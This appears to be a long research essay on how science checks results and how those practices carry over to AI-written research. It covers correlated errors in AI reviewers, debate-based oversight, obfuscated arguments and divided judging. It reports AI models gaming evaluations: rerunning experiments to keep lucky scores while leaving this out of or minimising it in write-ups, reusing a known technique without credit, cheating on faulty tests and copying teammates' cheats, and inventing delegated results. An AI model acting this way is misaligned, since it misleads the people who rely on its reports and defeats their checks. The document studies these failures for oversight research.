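The usual argument is that scientists find errors in one another's results when they build on them. In *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) asked 60 of the scientists who screen submissions for the journal *Science* how this works. Hardly any repeated a study just to test it. A biochemist said, "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it." But they often repeated parts of a study in order to use them.

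Peterson and Panofsky call this second kind of repetition *integrative*, in contrast to *diagnostic* replication, which follows the original method faithfully and accepts whatever result it gives. In an integrative replication, the scientist wants the effect to appear and will change the materials or procedure until it does. Success is decent evidence that the effect exists, but failure is harder to interpret because the scientist may have changed something important. After a failure, she will often just move on to another project.

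Integrative replication works best in fields with standard procedures, where a failure is hard to blame on technique. It also sensibly concentrates limited money on checking the results that matter most to other researchers. But a result that nobody wants to build on goes unchecked, and it can still influence a doctor or a government that reads the paper.

Even a failed attempt to build on a result may never be published. Suppose other laboratories try to build on one wrong result in five, recognise the problem half the time, and publish half of the problems they recognise. Only 5 per cent of wrong results will then be corrected in the literature (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but corrections really are lost at each step. ReproSci's *Fly immunity*, from a project on how fruit flies fight infection, notes that later papers often contradict a wrong claim discreetly or ignore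 it. Newcomers then waste time on claims that specialists know to avoid.

Authors seldom correct their own mistakes publicly, according to Rohrer (2021) in *A self-correcting fallacy*, a study of psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings. They find it difficult and fear for their reputations. A published correction may not help much either. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel (2023) observes that influential findings in the social sciences are still cited after they fail to replicate, and that most readers overlook the replication.

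So science corrects itself when other people depend on a result, in fields where they can tell a false result from a failed technique. Elsewhere, someone has to look for errors deliberately. SCORE drew its papers at random, so it could test claims nobody was planning to use. Looking for errors takes time. EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* reports that the fruit-fly project took six years to assess 400 papers, some more than half a century old. One proposal is to create a separate career for researchers who only check other people's work, and to reward them equally whether or not a result holds up.

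## How does checking an AI's work differ from checking a colleague's?

Bell Labs fired Jan Hendrik Schön for inventing data, and his old university later took away his doctorate. An AI system that invents data has no job or doctorate to lose. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that scientific checking has always relied on such consequences. Scientists accept a colleague's explanation partly because she would have to answer questions about it and would lose standing if it proved false.

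The threat did not stop Schön, and most scientists would not invent data anyway. Having a career to lose probably matters more because it makes an honest author check her work before she signs it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that this first check can disappear when AI agents do the work. They gave groups of agents a short description of a topic or field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Either of them could still sign the papers and take responsibility for them, but would be vouching for a lot of work that neither had read.

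An AI's draft also gives readers fewer clues about where to look for errors. A colleague's draft often becomes vague or leaves out a detail where she is unsure, but a language model can write a guess as smoothly as a fact. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while using AI to explore the literature, and the output's confident tone made it harder for them to tell which parts most needed scrutiny.

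### Checks that might offend a colleague

Schön's senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, never went to watch the measurements. Asking to watch a colleague work, or to see all her failed attempts, can sound like an accusation, but nobody has to worry about offending an AI system.

A checker can make an AI do the same analysis ten times. If it reaches a conclusion in only six of the runs, the conclusion depends partly on chance. Reruns are less useful against a mistake the model makes every time, like the error caused by OPERA's loose cable. Mo adds that companies sometimes change the model behind a service without saying so, so a rerun next year may test a different system.

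The checker can also ask the AI as many questions as she likes, but Mo warns that its answers may not reflect how it reached its result. It is safer to ask questions whose answers the checker can confirm herself, such as which row of the data file a number came from.

Before relying on an AI system, a researcher can test it on hundreds of problems with known answers or planted errors. Few colleagues would agree to that much testing before anyone read their paper. But the test problems have to resemble the real work, and their answers must not have been in the system's training data.

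Finally, software can record every command an AI system gives and every result it discards. Mo describes a study by Luo and colleagues in which two AI research systems sometimes chose favourable tests, or ran many experiments and kept the best result. Reviewers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers and needed the logs and code to detect them. A human author can do the same without leaving a record.

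Developers often fail to publish such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's "random" choices) or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### How many reviewers is a panel of AI models worth?

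AI reviewers are cheap enough to use ten of them, but the extra nine add less if they often make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose n reviewers each score a paper, and each score contains an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread). Let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of the average score is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ].

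The first term in the brackets comes from the reviewers' separate errors and the second from the errors they share. If the reviewers were independent, m of them would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. As the number of reviewers grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such reviewers would be equivalent to slightly less than two.

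*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

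Other researchers have measured correlations on different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for products in online shops. *RoPoLL* (2026) had 13 models rate the quality of answers, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each average correlation.

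| Study | AI judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.9 to 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The *RoPoLL* figures probably overstate the problem, because they compare the judges' scores rather than their errors, and two judges who are both right will also give similar scores.

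People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same kind of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. That comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them shared counted as the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, whose predictions can be checked against what happened. Those correlations make ten forecasters equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent ones. A panel of colleagues therefore seems to lose fewer independent opinions to correlated mistakes than a panel of AI models does.

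Choosing models from different companies may help a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the two models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models, found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may share more of the mistakes they still make. Many of the models in these studies are now old, and the figures for current ones could differ.

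The formula applies to averages, and roughly to majority votes, but someone looking for errors doesn't have to take a vote. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss 9 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5 per cent.

The second reviewer is less useful than an independent one would be, but still finds about a third of what the first missed. This fits Litvak's finding that several AI reviewers together caught more planted errors than the best one did alone.

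A vote can lose this benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so they could outvote a model that was right. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. So if one AI reviewer out of ten objects, it makes sense to look into the objection rather than overrule it, although this means dealing with more false alarms.

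### What experts found when they checked AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. People had recently published such a technique, called SDPO, in a paper that neither model had seen, so Epoch could compare the results. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

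The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The score from a training run varies by chance, and both models repeated nearly identical runs until one came out well, which can make a useless technique look good. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both also presented their techniques as more original than they were.

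People discovered this by reading the logs. A human researcher who had quietly done the same would have left no such logs. But people also had to check every result, so the models saved them less work than a reader of the write-ups would think.

Epoch's test also showed how quickly a known case can stop being useful for checking an AI. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, which was probably in its training data, and did not mention where the idea came from.

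In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one research question each, taken from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so were best placed to judge, reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

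The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and drew overly broad conclusions. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's input data had changed, found that none worked well, and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Hedging everything hides a paper's weak parts just as effectively as a confident tone does, and David Africa found the other paper so heavily hedged that he often could not tell what the agent had done.

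The test was small, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were clearly poor. They also looked for dishonesty and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to strengthen their conclusions. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments went badly.

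When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a negative result honestly. Yet Sol was one of the two models that inflated their results for Epoch, possibly because Epoch asked for a technique that beat a given score, which rewarded a lucky run. When a colleague reports a negative result honestly, we usually trust her next report a little more. Sol's behaviour suggests that doing the same with an AI system is risky when the task changes.

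Findings like these can go out of date quickly. In Epoch's first attempt to automate one of its researchers' jobs, AI failed every task. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 per cent on a larger set of Epoch's regular tasks, judged by the standards Epoch applies to human work.

### The laboratory that reported new compounds

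In November 2023 a team in California reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, had tried to make 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and had succeeded with 41. Computers had predicted that the compounds should exist. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software classified each attempt as a success or failure based on X-ray measurements.

X-rays scatter from a crystalline powder at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify the powder, the software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its predicted pattern matches the measured one. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Leeman and colleagues published objections in 2024 that questioned whether the automated refinement was reliable and said the team had neglected compositional disorder.

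A predicted crystal usually has each kind of atom in its own set of positions, but in a real powder, two similar metals may share the same positions at random. This disordered material can produce almost the same X-ray pattern as the predicted one, so a material chemists have known about for years may be mistaken for a new one. To notice the mistake, a checker has to know what the predictions assume about order and how poorly X-rays can distinguish some ordered crystals from disordered ones. This check requires knowledge from more than one field, and each part of the laboratory could have worked as designed without anyone doing it.

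In a 2026 correction, the team stood by 36 of its 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction also removes a compound that had been in the training data and explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform rather than new to science. So the laboratory seems to have made most of what it set out to make, but the more exciting claim, that the compounds were new, did not hold up.

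Human scientists had signed the paper, and they too could have asked a crystallographer to check every result before publication. A-Lab's users now do something like this. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a newer program ranks several possible explanations of each X-ray pattern, and human experts then evaluate its conclusions.

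### When agents can see one another's work

AI agents that work together can also pick up faults from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. Vaid told them not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

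Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer passed only 1 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still see the rejected code, and 34 per cent of them went on to cheat. We can't tell how many of the cheaters were copying. In another of Vaid's experiments, a third of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the tests.

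The timing of a warning made a clearer difference. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20 per cent cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82 per cent if the check had already accepted it. The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An accurate reviewer may therefore not be enough when agents check other agents. An agent that can see mistakes earlier reviewers let through may take them as permission to make the same ones. Vaid tested agents that wrote code, not agents that reviewed it, so we do not know whether reviewers would also lower their standards. If they did, their errors would be even more correlated than their training already makes them.

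A simple precaution is to use a fresh agent for each review. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, not much above the 32 per cent among agents that had never seen a cheat. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result. Vaid also recommends that a system not label work as accepted until the work has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

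### Rerunning every computation

There is still a good case for AI checkers, because without them, usually nobody checks. Even SCORE, with its 865 researchers, attempted to reproduce only 143 papers. An AI system can rerun every computation in a paper and open every source the paper cites.

Kirgis and colleagues saw some of this when their lead agents gave parts of the work to other agents, with instructions to double-check the results they got back. The other agents misreported or invented results five times, and the lead agents caught all five. In one project, a new experiment briefly seemed to overturn the disappointing main result. The agent checked the statistics and found an error, even though correcting it made the paper less exciting. Axiom's agents had found Walter's mistake in much the same way, by working through every step.

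AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found in the two rejected papers, including the hand-picked data. But the AI reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance through many rounds of revision. This is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

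Rerunning work helps most when the mistake was in how it was carried out. A checker who trained models with Fable 5's technique several times from scratch and averaged the scores would probably have found no improvement. But rerunning A-Lab's software on the same X-ray patterns would have produced the same compounds again. To find the mistake there, somebody had to ask whether a disordered material would fit the patterns equally well.

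## What have experiments with non-expert judges of AI answers found?

The researchers who rejected the two AI-written papers had already worked on the same questions. Most people who need to judge an AI's answer lack that experience, so researchers have tested ways for non-experts to do it. Two of these methods copy scientific practices: adversarial criticism, in which a rival looks for faults in the work, and dividing the checking among many people.

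### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. A judge who could not have found a mistake herself may still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

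*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and a second system reviews it.

1. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, which uses ready-made code from a library, and says the library does not behave as the author claims.
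4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

A human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code. This does not catch faults that the reviewer never raised.

In 2018, debate in ordinary language was only a proposal. *AI safety via debate* reports one basic experiment, which used images of handwritten digits.

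### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

Early results were mixed. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit from showing people arguments for both answers, followed by counter-arguments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people working without it, even though the assistant had no opponent.

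In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and their quotations, which software checked against the text. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

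| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89 per cent of such questions right, so debate almost made up for the judges not seeing the text. AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

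But much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. It used AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, though this is a weak comparison because the adviser was wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the source article but otherwise made little or no difference.

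Kenton's team also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing when its answer was wrong.

### What the newest experiments found

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

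Before the debate, 41 per cent of participants chose the right answer, and afterwards 58 per cent did. A single adviser brought no improvement. Debate corrected many mistaken opinions, but tossing a coin would have given 50 per cent, so one such judge is too unreliable to depend on. Combining several people's verdicts, and giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised the figure to 65 per cent. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. Similarly, discussion made grant panels agree more without clearly making them more accurate.

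AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. In an earlier study of disputed claims about Covid-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. Whether an AI can stand in for a human judge therefore depends on the model and the task.

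People are also swayed by rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on its first point. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

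This probably overstates the danger somewhat. Liu's team kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent is supposed to do.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models, reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising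 them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic that knows no more than the judge adds little.

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so debate in this setting worked much like a single referee's report.

Developers could also use a judge's verdicts to train a model. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic that trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one, and stayed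 near its peak. (Training with the correct answers reached 77.3.)

Without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but Kenton's team acknowledge that the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly.

### Giving each judge one piece

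In a debate, one judge must still follow the whole exchange. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each saw only one step of it.

An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each with supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw a smaller claim and its quotations, while others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the smaller claims were true. Ought accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

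Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. With the most favourable way of combining them, which it chose after seeing the data, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With another reasonable setting, it accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Judges made some mistakes because they lacked context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the characters were called "kids" and "brats" in the quotations. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to show it.

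In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges also overlooked missing evidence. For example, one argument established that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, then concluded that the reviewer was glad its political message was spreading. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Unlike the chemist and the toxicologist in the water example, the person judging that step had the job of checking whether the parts supported the conclusion. Giving someone this job is not enough, because they can still miss the gap.

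### When neither side can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know such an argument is wrong, but neither can say which step fails.

They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1. It actually leaves 7,020, so the honest debater knows that 8,633 has smaller factors, though this calculation doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater then argues:

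- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 46;
- it has no factor from 47 to 92;
- any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93, so 8,633 is prime.

With a number this small, the honest debater can find 89 by searching. But Barnes and Christiano use a 617-digit number from cryptography. A similar test quickly shows that it is not prime, though finding a factor would take far too much computation. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the two ranges contains a factor, but not which one. If she guesses, the dishonest debater can split that range into smaller ones, and the honest debater will almost certainly challenge a range that has no factors.

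A judge might learn to distrust this argument, but Barnes and Christiano say they could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they were studying. The method is to pick a natural-sounding claim that would support the wrong answer but has about an even chance of being true, argue for it, and repeat. After many rounds, some of the argument's claims are false, but even its author may not know which.

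Spot checks do not help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it, so the judge usually can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

An obfuscated argument lacks convertibility, because knowing that its conclusion is false does not help anyone find the error. Group theorists could pool their knowledge to find a mistake in the classification of finite simple groups, but the two debaters cannot find the error in an obfuscated argument even by working together.

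*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if an AI system is asked to write out its argument in steps that people can check, the result can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano note that a human expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

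### What does prover–estimator debate prove?

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge.

Prover–estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is designed to avoid this. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover scores well only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error.

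Suppose a prover offers 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true and still be sure that one is false and the conclusion fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen's team prove two results:

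- An honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is *stable*.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that prevents it, on average, from gaining much by giving wrong answers. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and this holds even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts rarely overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

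probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If we pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all of 300 claims to be true, one error in a random place is enough. Each claim then has only a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 300.

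If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, it will tend to lose even though its conclusion is true. The method thus sacrifices some correct answers to avoid rewarding wrong ones. (The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability. Three co-authors of the July 2026 version found and fixed it.)

Brown-Cohen's team expect stability to hold in empirical science, where a conclusion often rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and prover–estimator debate for the rest. That seems reasonable for a review of many drug trials. A 300-page plan for a city's water may be closer to a mathematical proof, because an error in any of its hundreds of claims about pipes and doses could make it unsafe.

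The requirement that the prover know every answer is harder to meet. The OPERA physicists could not have known whether their time signal was arriving late until they inspected their equipment. Irving adds that the two AIs need similar abilities, because a much stronger prover could construct arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. A person must also be able to judge the final claim correctly, which is doubtful if it is a cross-domain step.

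### How far are these experiments from a long report?

Irving says that experiments since Barnes and Christiano's work have had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. A test with 100 judges measures accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, so it would probably not show an effect if obfuscated arguments misled judges in one debate out of 20. Most debates have also been too short to contain an argument with hundreds of steps.

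| Study | Judges | Subject | What each judge read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI | A story | Up to 900 words of debate |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI | One scientific or technological question | Up to 600 words of debate |
| Liu and colleagues | People | A detective mystery | Six short speeches |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | A programming or logic problem | A solution and arguments about it |
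| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | AI | A mathematics problem | A solution and a critique of up to 150 words |
| Ought | People | A film review | One step of an argument |

No one in these studies judged a long report that combined several fields. The 2024 experiment by Kenton's team covered many subjects, but each question stood alone. The 2026 paper lists long documents and open-ended research among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but it tested only mathematics. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on whether debate or divided judging would work on a long output that spans several fields.

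Irving wants better-designed experiments with human participants, and a high standard for success. An improvement in a judge's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent can be statistically significant and still leave the judge wrong about two times out of five.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, suggests learning from how science discovers things nobody knew beforehand. One way is to test ideas against real-world outcomes, such as whether they solve practical problems or predict experiments correctly. He is more sceptical of methods that reward whatever a judge approves of, including peer review and debate. He points out that whole fields have learned to produce publishable results that did not replicate.

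Outcomes can arrive too late to help with a decision, but Hubinger notes that people can use forecasts to reward good ideas earlier. It might take years to find out whether the water plan had harmed children, but within months the city could try the new disinfectant in a few unoccupied buildings and compare the lead in their water with the plan's forecast.

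## Which scientific practices carry over to long AI outputs that span several fields, and which fail?

The city could test the water plan's lead forecast by trying a new disinfectant in empty buildings, but it would have to check most of the 300 pages in other ways. Scientists have long experience with such checking. To judge whether one of their practices would work on a long AI output, we can ask what made it work in science, whether that condition holds when an AI did the work, and, if not, what could replace it.

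| Practice | What made it work in science | Does that hold for AI output? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal checking | Experts agreed on a formal statement, and a kernel checked every step | Only for the mathematical parts | Carries over for those parts. People must still match the statements and check the premises |
| Rerunning | Authors kept their data and code | Yes, if software logs everything | Carries over, but repeats any mistaken assumption |
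| Independent duplication | Separate teams used different instruments and made different mistakes | Partly, because AI models make correlated errors | Carries over in part. Use different models, and collect the key data a second way |
| Planted errors | Checkers could not tell planted errors from real ones | Yes, if people can make realistic ones | Carries over |
| Specialist referees | Each referee could judge most of what she read | Only within one field | Carries over in part. Ask specialists to rule on objections, and give cross-domain steps to pairs |
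| Reputation | The author had a lasting record and a career to lose | Hardly | Fails. Use measured results on similar reports |
| Co-author sign-off | Co-authors had done or seen part of the work | No | Fails. Have people sign for the particular checks they made |
| Waiting for others to build on a result | Others soon used it, and could tell a false result from a failed technique | Rarely, for a one-off plan | Fails. Run a small trial before the main decision |

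Practices that examine the work itself carry over better than practices that depend on the author. Some of these verdicts are debatable, however.

### What should specialists do?

Specialists who are each sent a chapter of a long report to check can misjudge many of its claims, even in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers, had AI systems write reports on questions from the researchers' own areas, and let each researcher choose the reports she felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims that the researchers checked were hidden tests with known answers. Working alone, the researchers judged only 60.8 per cent of these correctly.

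AI systems then checked the same claims. When a system disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to submit evidence, and a researcher decided whether that evidence was stronger than the existing reasons. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, the researchers' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9 per cent. They may have improved partly because they saw the same claims again. In addition, about four in five of the hidden claims were false or unsupported, probably far more than in an ordinary report.

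Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest a different job for referees. AI reviewers could search the report and raise objections with evidence, and specialists could rule on the objections. This would also save specialists time, because checking one claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds of claims. But specialists wouldn't hear about errors that every AI reviewer missed, so they should still check for themselves the few claims that matter most to the decision.

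### Is a second AI report worth having?

Duplicating work independently is expensive in physics, but anyone can ask a second AI system to write the same report again. If the two reports disagree about an important figure, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because ten AI reviewers may be only as informative as two or three independent ones.

Pooling reviews from different models helped Litvak find more planted errors. When the same model was run three times on each paper, the extra runs found no new ones, so the gain came from using different models. The best single model cost about 30 cents a paper, so there is little reason to use only one.

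Different models can still reach the same wrong conclusion if they are given the same faulty survey map. The ATLAS and CMS teams built different detectors partly to avoid such shared errors. The equivalent for a report is to measure the most important quantities again.

### Who can answer for the report?

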